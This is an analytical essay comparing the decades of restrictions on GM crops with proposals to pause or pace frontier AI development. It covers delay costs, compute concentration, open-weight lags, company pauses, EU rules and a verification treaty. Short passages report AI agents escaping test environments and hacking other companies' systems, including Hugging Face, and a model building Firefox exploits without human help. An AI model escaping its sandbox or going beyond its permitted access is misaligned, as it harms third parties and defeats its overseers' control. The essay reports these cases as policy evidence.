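India approved Bt cotton in 2002, a few months after officials discovered thousands of hectares of it growing illegally in Gujarat. But in April 2024 it was still the only GM crop grown in the country. A GM mustard developed by public-sector scientists in Delhi was held up in the Supreme Court, where two judges disagreed that July about whether its approval was valid.

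### Golden Rice in the Philippines

Philippine regulators approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the public institute that developed the local variety. The rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A Bt eggplant received its permit in 2022.

On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the Golden Rice permit and stopped work on both crops. It used a *writ of kalikasan*, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Few new products could pass such a test. PhilRice argued that the opponents should have appealed to the agriculture department first, but the court called this "unreasonable" because the case involved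 the public's right to health, the Inquirer reported.

PhilRice took the case to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing it in December 2025. The ruling remained in force, and government projects to support the two crops had stopped.

The Philippines still grows and approves GM crops. Farmers there had 741,000 hectares of GM maize in early 2025, and regulators had approved 225 GM events for food, feed, processing or planting. In April 2026 they approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, objected that biosafety safeguards were weak and that the rice could harm farmers' livelihoods (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, 2026). If opponents bring a similar case, a court could block the new rice as it did Golden Rice.

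The biotechnology industry seems to see judges as the main obstacle. ISAAA has held workshops for the Philippine judiciary with the seed company Bayer and a trade association. Participants at the 2025 workshop called for a "calibrated, risk-based application" of the precautionary principle.

### China and Ghana open their fields

China has grown GM cotton since 1997 and has long imported GM soybeans for animal feed. In 2009 its agriculture ministry certified an insect-resistant GM rice as safe, but the government never let farmers grow it commercially. In 2013 President Xi Jinping warned against letting foreign companies dominate the Chinese market for GM products. The government licensed companies to sell GM maize and soybean seed at the end of 2023, when Chinese companies had their own GM traits to sell.

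European caution therefore explains little of China's delay. The delay also protected domestic companies, and once they were ready, the government acted quickly enough for the country's GM crop area to grow 79 percent in 2025.

Ghanaian farmers began growing their country's first GM crop, a cowpea, in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global. The plant resists the pod borer, an insect that destroys much of the harvest. Ghana's regulator approved it in 2022. A campaign group had been trying to stop GM crops in court since 2015, but the High Court dismissed its case in May 2024. Nigeria had launched the same type of cowpea in 2021.

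### What did the delays cost?

Wesseler and colleagues estimated the cost of delaying insect-resistant cowpea in Benin, Niger and Nigeria, insect-resistant maize in Kenya, and disease-resistant banana in Uganda. They started from earlier estimates of how much each crop would raise yields, such as 12.5 percent for cowpea. They assumed adoption would rise gradually to 40 percent over 20 years, and used a model of supply and demand to calculate the gains to farmers and consumers. They also estimated how many fewer children would be stunted, meaning too short for their age because of poor nutrition or health, and valued each case avoided at $1,000. They then calculated the cost of a delay as the value lost by receiving these benefits later, using a discount rate of 4 percent a year.

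The table gives their results for a one-year delay, using two methods of estimating the effect of extra food on stunting.

| Country and crop | Higher estimate ($ million) | Lower estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, banana | 97.4 | 57.0 |
| Kenya, maize | 49.8 | 21.9 |
| Nigeria, cowpea | 46.6 | 33.1 |
| Niger, cowpea | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Benin, cowpea | 2.4 | 2.0 |

They also calculated that a one-year delay in Nigeria would lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on how many farmers adopt the crop and how much their families' diets improve. For Kenya, their estimate of the benefit from reduced stunting falls from $31 million to $3 million when they switch methods.

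The study found that a delay would be justified if a government expected the crop to cause harm worth about 68 percent of its benefits. This calculation includes the value of learning more in the meantime.

The main objection is that the researchers assumed the crops worked and were ready, and that only regulators were delaying them. They wrote that Uganda could have introduced a banana resistant to black sigatoka, a fungal disease, in 2007. But field trials began only that year, and the researchers acknowledge in a note that the banana's status is unknown. If it failed in trials, the regulators did not deprive Ugandans of a working crop. The cowpea did work, but Nigerian farmers received it four years later than the researchers expected, partly because producing enough seed took time.

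The estimates are too low in some respects. They include the calories in cowpea but not its protein, and they leave out the benefits of using less pesticide and saving labour. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* describes a three-year survey in South Africa in which women who grew GM maize spent 10 to 12 fewer days per season weeding by hand. But the figures are best read as the loss from delaying a successful crop, which is greater than the expected loss from delaying an untested one.

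### Which restrictions ended, and which held?

Restrictions ended where the government wanted the crop and nobody could overrule it, or where opponents went to court and lost.

| Country | Restriction | Latest position | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No commercial GM maize or soybeans until 2023 | Ended, and planting is growing fast | Government |
| Ghana | No GM crops until 2025 | Ended for cowpea | Regulator, after a court dismissed a challenge |
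| Kenya | Ban on GM crops and food imports from 2012 | Cotton allowed; food imports still blocked in September 2026 | Courts, against the government |
| Philippines | Golden Rice and Bt eggplant halted in 2024 | Still halted in December 2025 | Courts, against the government |
| India | Bt brinjal halted in 2010 | No GM food crop in the fields in April 2024 | Minister |
| Zambia | GM food aid refused in 2002 | No commercial GM crops | Government |
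| Tanzania | No GM crops | Reaffirmed in 2025 | Government |

Governments and courts have also been more reluctant to allow GM versions of foods that people eat directly. Cotton came first in India, China and Kenya, and most Philippine GM maize becomes animal feed. Bangladesh's brinjal and Ghana's cowpea, both food crops, are exceptions.

Two other explanations fit the cases less well. Hostility to foreign seed companies cannot be the whole problem, because Golden Rice and Indian mustard were held up even though they were publicly owned. Hunger has not reliably ended restrictions either. Zambia refused GM maize during a food crisis, and although drought helped persuade Kenya's Cabinet to lift its ban, the courts kept the maize out through the next drought.

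European influence probably mattered more when these restrictions began than it does now. Kenyan and Philippine campaigners can rely on their own constitutions and courts, so the EU's decision to relax its rules on gene editing gives them no legal reason to stop.

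## How far does frontier AI resemble GM crops?

Frontier AI differs from GM crops in most of the features that made European restrictions effective. Foreign buyers have less power over AI developers than over wheat growers, models cross borders more easily than grain, and governments want AI more than they wanted herbicide-tolerant soybeans. The main exception is that very few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, have enough compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) to build the best systems.

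| Feature | GM crops | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Compared with GM crops, AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's refusal | Can cost a whole country's growers their market | Costs a developer its own sales there | Harder to restrict |
| Border checks | Inspectors can test grain | Officials can check chips but not downloads | Harder |
| Who can make it | Seed companies and many public institutes | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Easier, if both countries agree |
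| Benefit to users | Little for shoppers | Plain to many users | Harder, at least for existing models |
| Value to governments | Mostly commercial | Economic and military | Harder |
| Speed of improvement | Years per product | Months per model | Harder under slow procedures |
| Profit without sales | Almost none | Possible through use inside the company | Harder |

### Buyers and borders

European buyers could deter GM wheat because traces of it might turn up in the grain of farmers who hadn't planted it. AI poses no equivalent risk of contamination. When Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns in 2023, OpenAI lost Italian users for a few weeks, but Americans had no reason to stop using the product or to ask the company to withdraw it. A large market can still influence how developers build a model, since one version that satisfies the strictest customer may cost less than two, but it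 has little influence over whether they build the model at all.

Border checks are also weaker for AI. Dutch inspectors could sequence the DNA in a shipment of soybean meal, but an open-weight model is a file that anyone can "download, run, and modify", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the institute as calling the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A government could forbid businesses to offer such a model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Seed can also spread without permission, as illegal Bt cotton did in Gujarat, but only as fast as the growing season allows.

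How much delay a national restriction could cause depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the closed ones that companies keep on their own servers. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

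Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag in general abilities since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates used different tests, so the higher figure in October is not evidence that the gap had widened again.

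A six-month-old model can still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help.

However, the lag measures how fast followers catch up while the leaders keep advancing, and the followers might be slower with no one to follow. Chinese companies have trained their models partly on the outputs of American ones, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, so an American halt would also leave them with less to copy. The true lag may already be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Even so, a country that stopped at today's level could expect foreign developers to match it within months, or perhaps about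 a year, unless they stopped too.

Chips are a better target for border controls, since they are physical objects that few factories can make. The United States restricts their export to China with some success, but many still get through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Companies can also rent chips without importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts China's use of foreign cloud services in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block the smuggling, the renting and the copying of model outputs at the same time.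 The effects are not yet known.

### How many companies and countries can build it

A public institute in Bangladesh was able to breed insect-resistant brinjal with American support and a gene developed elsewhere, but nobody can train a frontier model on that kind of budget. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg calculated from Epoch AI's database that the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

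Even China is far behind in hardware. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

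*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and attributes much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to export controls. The gap looks smaller in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which counts 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, but these figures include ordinary data centres as well as those built for AI. The foreign chips that Chinese companies rent matter more, since they add up to about 12 times the Horinger site.

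Because of this concentration, the effect of a restriction depends heavily on which country imposes it. The EU was a large customer for GM crops but a minor producer, so farmers in the Americas kept growing them during its moratorium. A European restriction on AI training would affect very little, but an American one would apply to most of the world's supply, a situation with no parallel in the GM record.

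But concentrated hardware has not produced an equally large lead in what models can do. The largest American site has some 14 times the capacity of Horinger, while the best Chinese open model trails by three months. Rented chips and copied outputs explain part of this, and clever engineering presumably explains some of the rest. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counted only four substantial providers of closed models in 2025 but many more developers of open ones. An agreement among the leaders would therefore need a way to deal with the many developers just behind them.

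### What users and governments gain

The first GM foods offered shoppers nothing they wanted, so these foods were easy to give up. AI, by contrast, has users who would miss it. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices ever did for any other transformative technology. In China, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

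AI's popularity may protect it less than these numbers suggest. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank that studied GM food as a precedent for other technologies, calls the evidence that benefits drive adoption "far from decisive". A halt to training would also let people keep the models they already have. They would miss out only on future improvements, much as European farmers missed out on maize varieties they had never grown.

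Governments mostly saw GM crops as a matter of trade and farm policy. China did hold back GM maize until its own companies were ready, but no country feared that falling behind in GM crops would lose it a war. Chip controls, by contrast, have become central to American AI policy, and a government that restricts its rival's chips to protect its lead has an obvious reason not to restrict its own companies. Testbiotech (2026) worries that this rivalry will spread to genetic engineering as AI becomes a tool for designing organisms, and that the United States, China and the EU will accept the risks of releasing these organisms in order to "win". This is a campaign group's forecast, but if it is right, competition over AI could weaken Europe's remaining GM rules.

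### Speed and private use

The procedures that regulated GM crops would be much too slow to keep up with AI. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous record and ahead of a trend that had already steepened in late 2024. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, quarterly additions would grow about twentyfold in the 1,207 days that Corteva waited for the EU to approve its maize. If a regulator took that long to review an AI model, hardly anyone would still want the model by the time of the decision.

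AI's faster pace also makes short delays matter more. A GM wheat that arrives six months late misses one sowing, while six months in AI is about twice the lead that the best closed models now have over the best open one. A government that waits could also learn more in that time, and the economic case for precaution depends on such learning. But its rules would go out of date sooner. Gene editing appeared eleven years after the EU passed its 2001 law, while a comparably unexpected advance could follow an AI law within a year or two.

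Unlike a seed company, which earns nothing from seed it doesn't sell, an AI developer can use a model for its own programming and research even if it never sells access to outsiders. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is already rising sharply. A ban on sales would remove much of a developer's income, which matters to companies that depend on outside investment, but it would not remove every reason to build the next model.

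Private use of AI is also harder to observe. GM developers had to plant their crops outdoors and notify the authorities first, a difference the Sentience Institute notes. Large data centres are visible from space, as the Horinger estimate shows, but satellite images cannot reveal whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Protesters and political allies

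These differences mostly concern economics and enforcement. The politics may be more alike, and some AI campaigners have studied the European GM protests as a model. One, who had joined AI protests himself, concluded in 2023 that small groups could have a large influence. He found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, yet stunts by a few activists in costume got wide coverage. A small AI demonstration in London also got wide coverage in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at a university. The campaigner thought the AI protesters' greatest weakness was their lack of political allies, since almost no politician in office then wanted a pause, whereas Green ministers had sat in several European governments.

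The first part of this is plausible but hard to test. The GM protests coincided with mad cow disease and with supermarkets competing to drop GM ingredients, so nobody can say how much the activists achieved by themselves.

The claim that the protesters lack allies may be out of date. AI was a prominent issue in the US elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. But politicians can campaign on AI without wanting to pause it, so the result does not prove that the protesters have gained allies.

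Any allies the protesters find in Congress will be in a weaker position than Europe's Greens were. A GM crop needed EU approval, so ministers who opposed it only had to deny it a qualified majority and hope that the Commission would not pursue approval. American developers generally do not need a regulator's permission to train a model, so their opponents have to win a majority for a new law. If Congress does nothing, developers can continue training models.

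Data centres are an exception because they usually need local permission. Neighbours may face noise and higher bills, yet they could use AI just as well if the company built the data centre elsewhere. They therefore have as little reason to accept it as European shoppers had to accept GM food. Local refusals could push construction to other places without reducing the total amount built.

The campaigner also stressed the importance of shocks such as mad cow disease. AI may have had a similar shock in October 2026, when researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people named it "Black October" and saw it as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working".

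### A warning about public trust

Others have used the history of GM crops to advise developers and governments on how to avoid a backlash. Andrew Grotto's essay *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing a long-awaited technology that most scientists and policymakers consider safe, while a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. The description would fit either GM crops or AI. Grotto warns that a technology can have expert support and still lose the public's trust.

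British scientists had made a similar point. In a press report reposted by Low (2017), the government's former chief scientist, Mark Walport, said that organisations could provoke a backlash against AI if they upset large parts of the public. Imperial College London told a parliamentary committee that too little regulation could lead to a reaction like the one against GM food if serious accidents occurred. ITIF and Reason draw the opposite lesson from the same events and fear too much regulation.

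Europe's experience gives Imperial's argument only limited support. The EU already required approval of GM crops when the first shipments arrived, and this did not prevent the backlash. Who developed the crops may have mattered more. IRGC (2018), a Swiss risk institute, points out that most GM crop research took place in the agrochemical industry, which had a very bad public relations record and was already a target for environmental campaigners. Food companies were far more sensitive to what customers thought. By that reasoning, people's trust in AI will depend heavily on what they already think of large technology companies.

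### Does the difference in scientific evidence matter?

The scientific case for the risk differs between the two debates. European scientific bodies examined GM crops one by one and objected to very few. Aerni (2019), in *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle*, treats Europe's rules as part of a growing hostility to expertise, in which politicians disregard facts and present this as foresight. Many of the warnings about AI come from people in the field. More than 30,000 people, including executives and academics, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Researchers have also measured some dangerous abilities directly, as in the attacks on Firefox. The evidence that AI could escape human control altogether is more indirect and more disputed.

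Advocates of slowing AI use this difference in two ways. They can dismiss the harm done by Europe's GM policy as the result of a mistaken fear, and therefore irrelevant to a policy based on a well-founded one. They can also argue that if governments held back crops that their own scientists considered safe, they should find it easier to hold back a technology that some of its builders call dangerous.

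Opponents deny that the difference is so large. ITIF argues that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits", and it regards fears about GM crops and advanced AI as similarly speculative. Calling these fears speculative assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because a harm that nobody has yet seen may still be likely. The argument also gives no weight to how bad the harm would be, which determines whether waiting is worthwhile when a decision is irreversible.

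The advocates' second argument also has a problem, because it assumes that evidence of danger leads governments to act. European ministers opposed maize 1507 after six favourable scientific opinions. Ordinary people often judge a technology by whether they find it acceptable rather than how risky it is, according to the Sentience Institute. Evidence seems to have had more influence on how long restrictions lasted. The WTO panel ruled against national bans that lacked a proper risk assessment, and the EU relaxed its rules on gene-edited plants with support from EFSA's advice. Better evidence of danger might therefore help more in keeping an AI restriction in place than in getting it adopted.

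### What one case can show

Europe's experience shows that a group of rich democracies can keep a profitable technology out of most of their fields for decades. It is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because people who want to show that technologies can be slowed choose a case where that happened. Comparing several technologies helps somewhat. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) looks at commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet, but describes its lessons as preliminary.

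An earlier pause in genetic engineering turned out differently. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists called a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms and later made GM crops possible. In February 1975 more than a hundred scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift it. They agreed on conditions for resuming, such as using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory and matching containment to the experiment. They also advised against work with some genes, including those that produce toxins. The US National Institutes of Health then adopted formal guidelines.

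That pause lasted about seven months before the scientists agreed to end it, while the European moratorium lasted more than five years. Both concerned the same basic technique, so the technology cannot explain the difference. The scientists controlled their own pause and wanted to get back to work. According to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, they also wanted to agree on rules before Congress imposed stricter ones. The article adds that a voluntary pause is harder to arrange in AI because most developers work for competing companies, whereas most of the scientists belonged to universities that collaborated.

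Governments sometimes restrain a technology that has military value, as the United States did with nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s, partly because tighter safety rules made new plants more expensive, though high interest rates and slower growth in demand also contributed. France meanwhile built enough reactors to provide most of its electricity. The United States kept its nuclear weapons even as it tightened the rules for civilian reactors, and a government could treat AI the same way, with strict rules for commercial developers and few for its armed forces.

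## What does the record imply for proposals to slow frontier AI?

The GM record and recent models of AI competition suggest that a company, a country or a large market acting alone could delay the most capable AI by about a year at most, and usually by much less. A longer delay would need an agreement that included both the United States and China, and it is unclear how long one would last.

| Who slows down | What they restrict | Closest GM episode | Likely result |
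|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own training runs, or its own use of new models | British supermarkets removing GM ingredients | Delay of days or weeks, unless rivals follow |
| One country | Development on its territory | India's halt to Bt brinjal | A stop at home, delay of months elsewhere, some relocation |
| A large market | Sales to its residents | EU import approvals | Redirection, and later launches in that market |
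| A group of governments | Large training runs and some research | The Cartagena Protocol | Delay of a year or more if the United States and China both take part, and redirection |

### How much delay can a partial pause cause?

Suppose the leading developers stop for *T* months and then resume at their old speed, while followers *g* months behind carry on at that same speed. The leaders now reach each new level of capability *T* months late, and the followers reach it *g* months after the leaders would have. The world gets the new capability from whoever arrives first, so

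*delay* ≤ min(*T*, *g*)

If the leaders pause for 12 months and the followers are three months behind, which is roughly the lag of the best Chinese open-weight model, the world frontier is delayed by three months. The followers catch up in month 3, and by the time the leaders restart in month 12, they are nine months behind. A longer pause would put the leaders further behind without adding to the delay. The formula gives a maximum because the leaders may keep buying chips during the pause and then make up some of the lost time.

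Copying could make the delay much longer, since followers may slow down when they have nobody to follow. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models followers who advance partly through their own research, at a speed *a*, and partly by copying, which closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less left to copy. If *a* is constant, the followers draw level after

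ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months

In Gan's main example, the followers start six months behind but need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because copying supplied 81 percent of their progress at first. He derived that percentage from another group's judgement of how long catching up would take, not from measurements. If copying supplied four fifths of the followers' progress in the three-month example, they would catch up in six months and then continue at a fifth of their old speed. After 12 months, the frontier would be nearly 11 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

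Movement of staff and capital could shorten the delay. If engineers and investors left the paused companies and made the followers a quarter faster, the followers would eliminate the whole delay by month 12. Europe's experience suggests that such moves are usually partial, because most of the GM field trials that disappeared there did not reappear in the United States. But AI companies have a better reason to move, because a model trained abroad can serve the same customers, whereas a potato bred for European fields was of little use elsewhere.

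### One company slows down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that efforts to prevent risks could keep up. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

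The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, expects much less from it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The formula would allow a delay of up to six weeks if every rival were at least that far behind. The estimate is smaller, probably because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

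Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research during the model's first 14 days. If the company keeps doing this as AI takes over more of the research, Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found a 37-day delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything).

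A short wait that recurs with every model therefore slows development more than a longer one-time pause. In Europe, the routine approval procedure has likewise kept GM crops out of fields for much longer than the moratorium did. But 14 days is still very little time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog.

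A company's restraint matters more if its rivals copy it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. British supermarkets are an encouraging precedent, because one small chain removed GM ingredients and its larger rivals soon followed. However, shoppers wanted GM-free food, and there is less evidence that AI customers want a company to delay its next model. Anthropic also lacks the position Monsanto had in wheat, where no rival was close to selling a similar product.

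Other companies have slowed down too, at least briefly. OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing. They wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

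Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, agree that each company can slow itself but not the others. They add that investors have bet on speed, and cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. They therefore ask companies to start with something cheaper than a pause, by answering three questions in public:

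- Who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

One proposal is for each AI company to make a named person responsible for every consequential decision, give an outside supervisor the authority to stop it, and publish how much time the company spends on building and on checking. A company could publish its answers on all three points next week without anyone else's agreement. Of the 50 older safeguards reviewed for the proposal, such as the football referee and the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line, almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a list of well-known safeguards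 leaves out the ones that nobody else copied.

The GM moratorium shows why publishing the names of those responsible for decisions might help slow AI, though it would not do so by itself. National governments and the Commission shared responsibility for approvals, so crops could wait for years without anyone formally refusing them. At an AI company with unclear responsibilities, a dangerous training run could instead go ahead because nobody has clear authority to stop it.

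### One country bans development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

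An American ban would affect far more AI development than a European one, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Even so, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have no obvious reason to understate what a pause could achieve. Gan's model, in which the supply of things to copy shrinks over time, gives 12 months.

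Four years after India halted Bt brinjal, farmers in Bangladesh were planting brinjal with the same gene. This is the closest GM parallel to a US ban on frontier AI, which could stop development in the United States while Chinese companies continued with techniques they had learned from American companies.

A ban on development might also leave Americans using foreign models, much as European farmers feed their animals GM soy that they are not allowed to grow. Outlawing those models too would not remove the open-weight copies people had already downloaded.

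Amodei rejects a ban and wants a law that regulates how companies develop AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with almost the same access as employees, and it would let the government block dangerous models. He would also make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and that this model is only slightly less capable.

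Lifland would rather pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that the country is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The GM record does not show whether pausing first would help in such negotiations, because the EU never used its moratorium to bargain for limits in other countries. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests starting with domestic rules, although the group's main plan begins with an international agreement.

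### A large market sets conditions of sale

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act mostly regulates what companies may sell or put into use in Europe. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the largest ones must also assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model is subject to these stricter rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

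Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). It can act against a model already on sale, but developers do not need its approval before selling one. Regulatory delay therefore benefits AI developers, whereas it kept GM crops off the market.

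The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. GM field trials had no such exemption. The exemption may soon matter. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe's rules would not cover some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development.

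The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Companies may continue with these uses in the meantime, whereas during the GM moratorium they had to wait until governments had finished writing the rules.

EU conditions on the sale of frontier models would probably lead developers to redirect spending to testing and documentation, or to adapt a model for European customers. Some may also launch later in Europe. The delay should mostly be limited to Europe, because an AI company can sell a model elsewhere on the day it is ready, whereas Argentine seed companies have to hold back a new soybean until the EU approves it. A trade complaint probably would not remove the conditions quickly, because the WTO case over GM crops changed Europe's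 approval system very little. Conditions of sale also give the EU little control over a company that uses its best model only for its own research.

### Governments agree on a limit

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. It would work as follows:

1. Governments find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They track new chips from the few factories that make them.
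2. Owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility.
3. Inspectors check whether the chips there are running existing models or training new ones.
4. The treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
5. Governments restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to enforce.

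The training limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much computing. The limit on unmonitored clusters is also strict. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach the amount of computing at which the treaty bans training. But they would reach the threshold for requiring approval in only a week, so a small cheater could still do some work unnoticed.

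Computing power is practical to monitor because frontier training needs a great deal of it in large, visible buildings. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in, and also considers chips that report their own location. Remote monitoring is less dependable for now. *Article VII*, a draft treaty article with commentary from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that chip owners could probably exploit security flaws to get around it.

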